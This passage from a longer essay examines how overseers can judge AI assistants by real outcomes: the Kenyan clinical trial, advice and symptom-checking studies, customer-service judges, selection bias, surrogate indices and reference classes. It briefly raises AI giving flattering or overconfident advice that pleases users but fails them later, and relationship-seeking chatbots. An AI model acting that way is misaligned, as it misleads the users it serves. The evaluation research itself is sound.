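*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed around patients' outcomes, which ran in Penda's clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen 52 of the 103 clinical officers who treated them. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool then decided which of the reported events counted as treatment failure. Treatment failed if the patient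 came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, so part of the outcome was itself a judgment about care.

Experts also rated the records of 2,000 visits. They didn't know which records involved AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. Yet treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

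Those raw rates are slightly worse with AI, but the main analysis leans in its favour. The estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer because they had randomised officers, not patients, and the officers with AI did much of their work in different clinics from the officers without it. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI patients and 13% of the others. If failures were more common in the clinics that treated more of the AI patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was, as the following example of two invented clinics shows.

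| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because more of the AI patients attend the clinic where failure is common. An imbalance like this between clinics is the most likely reason for the reversal in the real trial, although a few officers with unusually many failures could also have caused it.

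The interval includes 1, so the care the experts preferred may have done nothing for patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with illnesses that pass by themselves. Even much better reasoning may therefore change few outcomes. The officers' treatment also seems to have changed less than their notes. They prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the trial found no significant difference in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of those cases.

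A supporter can reply that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The estimated benefit was about half that, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Two weeks was also too short to see the results of better care for a long-term illness.

The supporter's argument is stronger, since most of the interval lies on the side of benefit, but the trial doesn't establish that there was any. Either way, the experts' ratings were a poor guide to the size of any gain, because a large improvement in the ratings went with at most about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The cost of antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04. This was a small benefit that people grading the notes wouldn't have looked for, although the researchers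 chose to examine spending only after the trial.

### Harmless advice about personal problems

Members of the public seem more willing than clinical officers to follow an AI's suggestions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies.

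During the trial, a small model checked every AI reply for harm, and the system replaced any reply it flagged. The researchers had trained the model on sample replies graded by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. When the researchers later read the flagged replies, they found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of all the AI's messages. Without the filter, 22 participants, just under 1%, would have received at least one such message. The true figures could be higher, because the researchers did not review replies that the filter had passed.

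Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. On a well-being score that combined ten questionnaires, the problem group scored slightly lower than the hobby group right after the conversation. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

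On harm, the grades and the outcomes were consistent. Graders found little dangerous advice, and people who received advice on their problems ended up no worse off than people who had talked about gardening or football. In every group, about 6% to 8% developed markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. But the advice also did no more good than a chat about hobbies, though someone reading the safe, sensible replies might well have expected it to. The trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did, because everyone in it talked to an AI.

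People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, where the estimated gap was larger (0.17, against 0.11 among people who had discussed a problem). Without that comparison, a company that surveyed only its own users could easily take the gap as proof that its advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

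The trial also compared eight versions of the adviser. Some were instructed to follow good practice in psychological therapy, and some to give concrete advice that people could act on. An evaluator might well reward either quality in a transcript, but neither set of instructions made a detectable difference to whether people followed the advice or how they felt later. Giving the model background information about the user raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, though not beyond that of the hobby group.

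### Where the help gets lost

Many people now ask an AI what is wrong with them before they see a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether this helps. In it, 1,298 people in the UK read scenarios about illnesses such as gallstones or a bleed around the brain. They had to choose the right kind of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

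When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the comparison group, who had no assigned model. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the comparison group.

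The gap between models and users is an imperfect measure of lost help. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also answering about an imaginary patient. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully, or might panic.

The transcripts show two points at which information went missing.

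| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model talking with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from people giving the model too little information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users had left out necessary details in their first message. Seven of the 16 mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

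The second drop came from people choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, barely better than if participants had chosen from the suggestions at random.

An evaluator who checked only whether the assistant mentioned a relevant condition would have passed about twice as many conversations as the number that led to a correct answer. The tenant's assistant could fail in the same way if it listed four possible defences and the tenant put the weakest one on the court form. A better evaluator would look for missing facts and for signs that the user had understood. Bean and colleagues read their 30 transcripts this way, but they already knew from the results that something had gone wrong. The study therefore supports the combined position, which uses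 outcomes to detect a problem and transcripts to help explain it.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, their success at identifying conditions was unrelated to real people's success, and their success at choosing care was only weakly related. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right care either every time or never, while real people's answers varied. A developer who relied on simulated patients would have overestimated how well real users would do and looked for faults in the wrong scenarios.

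### Satisfying conversations that fail

The Penda and Security Institute trials compared groups, so they can't show whether an evaluator can tell a successful conversation from a failed one. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this at Amazon with AI customer service agents. Companies often choose between such agents by having a model judge score transcripts of each one talking to simulated customers. *GAUGE* used retail and airline tasks in which software can check whether the agent did what the customer needed, mostly by inspecting the company's database after the conversation.

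Three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing which tasks had succeeded. They agreed closely about how satisfying each conversation was, but their ratings barely correlated with success (−0.147) and, if anything, in the wrong direction. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 23 had failed. Ratings of clarity, respect and apparent helpfulness predicted success no better. The researchers had also deliberately impaired some of the agents. Among these, people gave the highest rating, 4.6 out of 7, to one whose conversation stopped partway through the task.

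Model judges varied greatly depending on the information and instructions they had. One kind read only the conversation and rated how it would have felt to the customer. The other kind also saw the customer's goal and every action the agent had taken, and its instructions gave priority to whether the agent solved the problem and followed company policy.

| Evaluator | Failures among conversations it rated highly | Failures among all conversations |
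|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model judge of how the conversation felt | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model judge of whether the agent solved the problem | 20.0% | 40.2% |

Selecting conversations with the judge of problem-solving halved the failure rate, so a judge can learn a good deal about success from a transcript if the transcript includes the agent's actions and the judge looks for the right thing. This judge did less well on the 150 transcripts that people had also rated, where 48% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 57% overall. The two judges had different evidence and different instructions, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered more.

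The better judge was much more reliable when rating agents than when rating single conversations. Its ranking of 25 versions had a correlation of 0.94 with their actual success rates. But the 25 ranged from weak to excellent, and a developer usually compares two versions that are similarly good. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge rated the worse one higher 31% of the time. Averaging four judges did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

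The human raters in this study were not the customers. A real customer would notice within days that a refund hadn't arrived, and might then give a very different rating. Success in the study also meant completing a task in a test system, which follows much more directly from the conversation than a tenant keeping their home does. An evaluator who could see whether the tenant's form had reached the court would have evidence similar to the better judge's, but would still have to predict the court's decision.

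Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at ratings from people who had used an AI maths tutor themselves, using data from Dou and colleagues. Of 31 conversations that users rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 ended in a wrong answer. That figure alone doesn't show that the ratings were useless, since lower-rated conversations might have ended in wrong answers even more often.

### What users know and what they expect

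Model judges' ratings had correlations above 0.8 with the human raters' satisfaction in the Amazon study. They did far worse in a study where the raters were the people who needed the help. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers a researcher's interests from their papers and writes reports on the scientific literature tailored to those interests. It did better than rival systems on most measures in tests with simulated users and model judges.

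The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the tool for their own work. The users were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest included nine common faults that the earlier tests had not measured. For example, the tool sometimes treated a point from one paper as true of all the user's work, or suggested narrowing a report so much that it would have left out useful material.

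Balepur and colleagues next asked four model judges to predict which outputs the users had disliked. The judges had the same papers and reports as the users, a definition of each fault and six worked examples. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None did significantly better than that. The test was deliberately hard, because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. A judge trained on many more examples might do better.

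The contrast with the Amazon study probably comes from what the raters knew. In that study, the raters and the judge were both reading about somebody else's problem. A user knows things that never enter the conversation, such as which ideas they have already tried. A model judge that agrees with hired raters may therefore still be a poor substitute for the user. But the 21 interviews measured only satisfaction with the reports, not whether the reports led to better research.

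The user's own rating has a different weakness, because it depends partly on what the user expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants made an image, wrote a message to an employer and invented funny acronyms. Before the tasks, the researchers showed each participant a page describing a model, which was sometimes better or worse than the one the participant would use.

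People who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, and how the model was described made no detectable difference. The quality of the work did not predict how a person's opinion of the model changed, which depended much more on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it.

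The link between quality and opinion may be stronger than it looked. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human raters' scores, roughly the same as the human raters had with one another. Grading errors of that size would make any real link look weaker. But the scores were accurate enough to show that stronger models produced better work, so a strong link between quality and opinion should have been at least partly visible. Each person reported both their opinion and whether their expectations were met in the same session, which may have made those two look more closely connected than they were.

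An overseer who compares ratings of a famous new model with ratings of an obscure one may therefore be comparing the models' reputations. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's name or measuring users' expectations in advance. With either remedy, the overseer still wouldn't know whether the user was better off a month later.

### Would newer models change the results?

The two Penda studies and the Security Institute's trial all used GPT-4o, and Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024. Developers have since released much stronger models. A stronger model in Penda's clinics might give more useful alerts, and more officers might then act on them, but it could not improve the outcomes of patients who would have recovered anyway.

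Giving the models more medical knowledge would have done little for the participants in Bean and colleagues' study, since the models already named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might help much more. Another trial with real users is needed to test whether newer models do this well enough to change people's decisions, because the models' performance on exam questions and with simulated patients didn't predict the failures in this one.

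Newer judges still rate many failed conversations as satisfying. In Bodhwani and colleagues' sample of 150 transcripts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rated how the conversations would have felt to a customer. Of those that each model rated as satisfying, 59.5% had failed, slightly more than in the whole sample.

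## Can outcomes be measured and credited to the AI?

The researchers in Kenya decided at random which officers got AI Consult, so they could credit it with a difference between officers who had it and those who didn't. Most companies know only who chose to use their assistant and, at best, how some of those people fared. An overseer has to work out what the assistant contributed from that information, preferably before the developer replaces the assistant.

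### People who seek help are different

A company can compare its users' outcomes with help to non-users' outcomes without it. Adding and subtracting what the users would have achieved without help splits the gap in two:

mean Y(1) of users − mean Y(0) of non-users = [mean Y(1) of users − mean Y(0) of users] + [mean Y(0) of users − mean Y(0) of non-users]

In words,

observed gap = effect on users + difference that would have existed anyway

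Selection bias, the difference between users and non-users that would have existed anyway, can make harmful help look useful. In this invented case, using the assistant lowers any tenant's chance of keeping the home by 5 percentage points, but organised tenants are much more likely to use it.

| Tenants | Number | Number who use the assistant | Keep home with it | Keep home without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
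| Organised | 500 | 400 | 65% | 70% |
| Disorganised | 500 | 100 | 25% | 30% |

Of the 500 users, 285 keep their homes (57%), compared with 190 of the 500 non-users (38%). The company could truthfully advertise that its users do 19 points better. Yet 310 of the 500 users (62%) would have kept their homes without the assistant. The assistant therefore lowers the users' rate by 5 points, but they still come out ahead because they would have done 24 points better than non-users without it. A similar difference between groups may explain why, in the Security Institute's trial, people who said they had followed the AI's advice fared better even if they had only discussed hobbies.

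Selection can also make harmless help look harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial in which the kinds of chatbot use researchers assigned had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have turned to it because they were already doing badly.

### Random assignment and its substitutes

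Random assignment makes the pre-existing difference zero on average, as long as people accept the group they are assigned to. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that programmers were increasingly unwilling to do this. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. METR began a new experiment that August, but some programmers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Returning programmers now seemed to be 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where programmers expected AI to help most.

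Another way to randomise is to pay existing users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or fourteen, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so someone reading their transcripts would have had little reason to suspect any effect on loneliness. The result applies only to people who would give up AI for $40 a week.

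People in a comparison group may also find a chatbot on their own, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among the main threats to such trials. Suppose 70% of tenants offered the assistant use it, and 30% of the comparison group use something just as good. The groups then differ in use by only 40 percentage points, so an assistant that adds 10 points to a user's chance of keeping their home would produce a gap of about 4 points. Detecting a 4-point gap takes roughly six times as many tenants as detecting a 10-point gap.

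Developers often release a new version to some users before others. If a lottery decides the order, this is a randomised trial for as long as the later users wait. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show a different order for GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026: it went first to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan, then to the cheaper Plus plan and to organisations. An overseer can still compare changes over time:

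effect = change among early users − change among late users

If success rises from 60% to 68% among Pro users who have the new version and from 50% to 55% among Plus users who are still waiting for it, its estimated effect is +3 points. This assumes that Pro users would also have gained 5 points without it. The assumption is more believable if the two groups' success rates had changed by similar amounts for months beforehand, but nobody can verify it for the period after the release. The later group must also wait long enough for the outcome to be measured before they get the new version. GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's paying users on 7 October, and free users began getting a different model, GPT-6 Luna, the next day. Comparing the two groups' outcomes six months later could not separate the effect of that release from the differences between the groups.

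Matching users with similar non-users works only if the records contain everything that affects both who uses the assistant and how they fare. In the invented case above, an overseer who knew which tenants were organised would compare users with non-users within each group and find the true effect of −5 points. But if the records misclassified a fifth of the organised tenants and a fifth of the disorganised ones, the matched comparison would show a benefit of about 13 points. Matching would then remove only about a quarter of the bias, even though the records covered the right trait and were fairly accurate.

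### How many users a study needs

Even with perfect random assignment, a study can be too small. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of an outcome in the two groups, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

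| Change in a bad outcome | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| falls from 50% to 45% | about 1,600 |
| falls from 2.0% to 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

The middle row roughly matches Penda's clinics, where treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. To detect a quarter fewer failures, Penda's trial would have needed more than twice as many patients as it had, and even more because the researchers randomised officers instead of patients.

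The last row could describe a severe harm, such as a suicide attempt or a poisoning. The trial would need 470,000 people, and its result would depend on about 70 cases, roughly 24 in the comparison group and 47 in the group with the assistant. But if ten million people used the assistant, the same increase in risk would mean a thousand more people harmed. Small trials offer little reassurance about such harms, because even when none of 1,000 users is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

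Large companies could find 470,000 users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that online platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Those experiments mostly measure what the platform records automatically, such as clicks and visits, but no company automatically learns that a user has been poisoned. Investigators can instead start with people who were harmed and check whether they were more likely to have used the assistant than similar people who were not harmed. They might need only hundreds of people, but the selection problem returns, because people in danger may be more likely to ask an AI for help. For rare and severe harms, an overseer therefore has to act on transcripts and individual reports long before outcome statistics could show whether the assistant caused the harm.

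### The model may be gone before the result arrives

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT's paying users on 9 July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices, reports that OpenAI plans to withdraw the model from ordinary chats on 23 December. A six-month follow-up with a tenant who used it on the first day would take place in January, after the planned withdrawal. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI altered the style and pacing of GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, so a study that started in April would have mixed two versions.

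Researchers can sometimes keep one version fixed. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October but still lets outside software use it, so a clinic whose own tool runs on it could finish a trial. But the trial would have tested a model that most people no longer use, and its value would depend on how well its results apply to the new model.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing data from an earlier trial to test a new version of a tool that flags high-risk patients. If the old and new versions flag the same patient, and doctors respond to the flag in the same way, changing the version makes no difference to that patient. Researchers can therefore reuse the old trial's data for such patients and recruit new ones mainly where the versions disagree. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening,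 this cut recruitment by 46.6%. The reduction depends on how often successive versions agree. When pairs of models were compared on the 5% of patients each rated most at risk, the overlap ranged from 64.8% for two similar sepsis models to 2.5% for two breast cancer models trained to predict different things. The method also requires that both trials recruit similar patients, define the outcome identically and lead to similar treatment.

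Cases where the versions disagree need stronger assumptions. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate limits on a new model's results instead of a single estimate. In a simplified example, a tool tells tenants which of several court forms to file. The old and new versions would have recommended the same form to 70% of tenants in an old trial, and 60% of those tenants kept their homes. Nobody has seen how the other 30% would fare with the new version, so its overall success rate could be from 42% to 72%.

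Experts then establish that, for the remaining 30%, the old version named the wrong form and the new one names the right form. With the wrong form, 40% of these tenants kept their homes. If the right form never leads to a worse result than the wrong one, the lower limit rises to 54%. That assumption might fail, for example if the right form provokes a landlord who wouldn't have reacted to the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that can show such an assumption is false but can't prove it true. They also account for the possibility that people may follow a model more readily once they know it is usually right, which would make its remaining mistakes more harmful.

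These methods suit tools that choose from a short list. Two versions of a chatbot rarely write the same reply, so an overseer would have to decide which differences matter. Both might name the same form, but one might explain it so clearly that twice as many tenants file it. Past outcomes are therefore a better guide to an update that corrects a few legal facts than to one that changes the assistant's tone or lets it file papers by itself.

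An overseer can avoid part of the problem by testing the effect of access to the service, including any updates the developer makes during the study. Sigerson and colleagues point out that such a study measures the effect of a sequence of versions. It could show that tenants are better off with the assistant, but not whether the latest update helped.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

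Waiting is less of a problem if something measurable in the first month predicts what happens in the sixth. Researchers call such a measure a proxy or a surrogate. A single early measure may miss much of what matters, so Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several into a "surrogate index".

An overseer would begin with past tenants whose results are already known, and work out how often tenants with each combination of early measures kept their homes. In a new randomised trial, the overseer would record only the early measures and give each tenant the success rate of past tenants with the same ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. With invented numbers:

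| After one month | Past tenants who kept their homes | New tenants with the assistant | New tenants with the standard page |
|---|---|---|---|
| no answer filed | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| answer filed | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| answer filed and payment plan agreed | 80% | 30% | 20% |

The average prediction is 53% with the assistant and 46% with the page, so after one month instead of six, the index predicts a benefit of 7 percentage points.

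*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed to estimate the final outcome from early measures. The new trial must assign people at random or otherwise remove selection bias. The assistant must affect the final outcome only through the early measures, and those measures must predict the outcome in the same way for new tenants as for past ones.

The assistant could easily break these conditions. If it helped tenants file weak answers, more would file, but the answers would help them less than past tenants' answers did. There may also be hidden differences between past tenants, since those who filed answers were probably more organised and might have kept their homes more often anyway. If filing and payment plans caused only half of the differences in the table, the true benefit would be 3.5 points. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding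 Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden differences of this kind can even reverse the result, so that a change increases early use of a service but drives people away in the long run.

The index can work well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to estimate how a policy would affect revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues report that experts from 15 online platforms seldom see an effect change direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

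The exceptions often concern quality. When Facebook weakened the part of its ranking system that held back clickbait, the affected users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattering or overconfident advice might likewise please users at first and fail them later. Records alone may not reveal such a reversal. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, statistical estimates from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The experts therefore prefer to build an index from past long-term experiments, but that takes at least as many experiments as the index has early measures, and few companies have enough. Assistant developers can start by running a few long trials to test whether their early measures predict long-term outcomes.

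Improvements in mood seem to be a poor early measure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which AI models that sought a relationship with users made them feel better in the moment than models that avoided one. But by the end of the month, the relationship-seeking models had produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health.

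### When users come back

Companies can measure within hours, and at almost no cost, whether people return. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses this measure to decide which versions of an assistant to test live. The researchers trained a model on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They ran each new version on the same 4,832 examples, scored its replies with this model, and adjusted the scores using past experiments. They compared these predictions with the change in engagement over seven days of live use.

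In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the unadjusted scores pointed clearly in the wrong direction 31 times. The adjusted predictions never did. Of the 75 adjusted predictions that were clear, 58 were right, and for the other 17 the live experiment found no clear change. Much of the improvement came from giving the system information about whether the new version belonged to a more or less capable tier of models than the old one. All 31 errors were in comparisons between tiers. The adjustment brought no clear gain in comparisons within a tier, which is what Meta mostly uses the system for.

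Li and colleagues warn that "engagement is not user welfare", and that a return within six hours may mean the assistant was useful or that it was not. A tenant might come back that afternoon because the draft answer was good, or because the court had rejected it. Another might never come back because the landlord had dropped the case. The predictions and the experiments both concerned engagement, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that anyone was better off.

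### Missing answers and unreliable ones

An overseer has to ask people about most other outcomes, and many don't reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. About a year later, only 439 of them (37%) answered again. If 60% of the people who answered a follow-up like this reported a good outcome, the rate among all the original users could be anywhere from 22% (if everyone who didn't reply had done badly) to 85% (if they had all done well).

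The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to reply and adjusts the results to match. This works only if they have correctly modelled why people drop out, which they can't check without the missing answers. A more direct remedy is to choose some of the non-responders at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by paying them. If 60% of the 37% who replied had a good outcome, and 40% of this follow-up group did, the estimate for everyone would be 0.37 × 60 + 0.63 × 40, or about 47%.

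A trial's results can be badly biased even when both groups respond at the same rate. Suppose the assistant has no effect, and half the tenants in each group keep their homes. With the assistant, 60% of those who keep their homes reply, because they are grateful, but 40% of those who lose them do. In the comparison group, half of both kinds reply. The response rate is 50% in each group, yet the assistant appears to raise success from 50% to 60%. Zhao and colleagues hoped that asking the comparison group to give up AI for a day would make the two groups drop out at similar rates. Two weeks after the experiment, 76% of the two-week group answered a further survey, against 66% of the one-day group. The survey still showed less loneliness in the two-week group, but this result is less secure than the experiment's.

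People who do reply may give inaccurate answers. In the same survey, the two-week group reported a much larger fall in AI use than the one-day group did, but the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The records were noisy, so a real change could have gone undetected. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the loneliness scores were self-reported too.

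People can be accurate about simple facts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 37 participants said they had not used the AI available to them, and chat records showed that 84% of them had sent it no messages. People are much less reliable about how much AI helped, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. The programmers in METR's first experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. A follow-up survey should therefore ask tenants whether they still have their home, and researchers should estimate the assistant's contribution by comparing those outcomes with the comparison group's. Court records are better than a survey, if tenants have consented to their use.

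### Where outcomes are quick and clear

How soon an overseer can use outcomes depends on the kind of help.

| Help with | Possible outcome | Typical wait | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a software fault | the program passes its tests | minutes | the tests may miss other faults |
| a refund | the money arrives | days | the customer may not have been entitled to it |
| learning | score on a test without AI | minutes to months | early gains may fade |
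| an eviction letter | the tenant keeps the home | months | courts, landlords and rent funds also affect it |
| a long-term illness | complications or death | years | the model will be long gone |
| loneliness | a questionnaire score | weeks to years | only the user can report it |
| a choice of career | none that everyone accepts | years | people want different things |

Learning is well suited to being judged by outcomes because researchers can take the assistant away and watch what people do alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* did this within a single session. About 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers directly, and the drop in later performance and persistence was concentrated among them. A reader of the transcripts would have seen correct answers to the questions participants asked. But participants chose how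 to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less persistent to begin with, so it is hard to say why the drop was concentrated in that group.

Career advice is among the hardest kinds of help to judge by outcomes. A user who turns down a promotion to spend more time at home may end up poorer but happier, and a study that measured only income would count the advice as a failure. The overseer could ask users beforehand what they hoped for and check years later whether they got it, but many will want something else by then.

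## Who counts as a similar user

An overseer who compares a user with similar people has to decide which similarities matter. Records of how other people fared after career advice don't help someone much if they want different things from a career. The same problem arises with tenants, patients and students. An overseer could group the same tenant with others by age, income, type of landlord or writing style, and each group could have a different success rate.

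### One tenant, many groups

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name that goes back to Hans Reichenbach. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) also credits him with the usual advice to choose the most specific class that has reliable statistics.

The advice fails when two specific classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the tenant rents from a company and has just found a job. Among past users, 45% of the 400 who rented from companies kept their homes, as did 70% of the 100 who had just found a job. Only two people were in both groups, and one of them kept their home, so the true rate for such tenants could be above 70%, below 45% or anywhere between. With more data, the overseer could eventually estimate that rate, but the tenant also has a particular judge, a particular debt and perhaps a disability, and no past user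 matches the tenant in every respect.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the reference class problem remains even if we treat the probability of a single event as a degree of belief instead of a tendency in the world, because people would still have to decide which facts should shape the belief. It cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's 2007 paper on how widely the problem applies.

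Some choices of reference class are plainly bad. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club where most attendants but few members were Black. A white woman handed Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Race did predict who worked there, but only for someone who ignored clothing, which was better evidence. All the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so she could have seen that he wasn't an attendant.

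Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't determine which class is right for one person. They argue that someone who makes thousands of forecasts is better placed, because the forecasts can match the records of many overlapping groups at once. Computer scientists call such forecasts multicalibrated. For every group on a list, the average forecast must be close to the share of members who had the outcome.

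An overseer can bring the average forecast for each group close to that group's actual outcomes by correcting the forecasts repeatedly. Suppose the forecasts for company tenants average 58%, but only 45% kept their homes. The overseer lowers each of those forecasts by 13 points. If company tenants are 40% of users, this cuts the average squared error by 0.4 × 0.13², or about 0.007. The change may make the forecasts for tenants with new jobs less accurate, so the overseer corrects those next and then checks every group again. Each correction lowers the squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the overseer eventually runs out of large corrections.

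The same idea can settle many disputes between rival forecasters. Suppose a developer's and a critic's forecasts both match the true rate for every group on the list, but often differ for individual tenants. The overseer groups together all the tenants for whom the developer's forecast is more than 5 points above the critic's. The two average forecasts for this group differ by more than 5 points, so at least one must miss the true rate by more than 2.5. The overseer uses the outcomes to find out which one, corrects it, and repeats the check. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, leaving out constant factors, about 34,000 cases would bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other for 95% of people.

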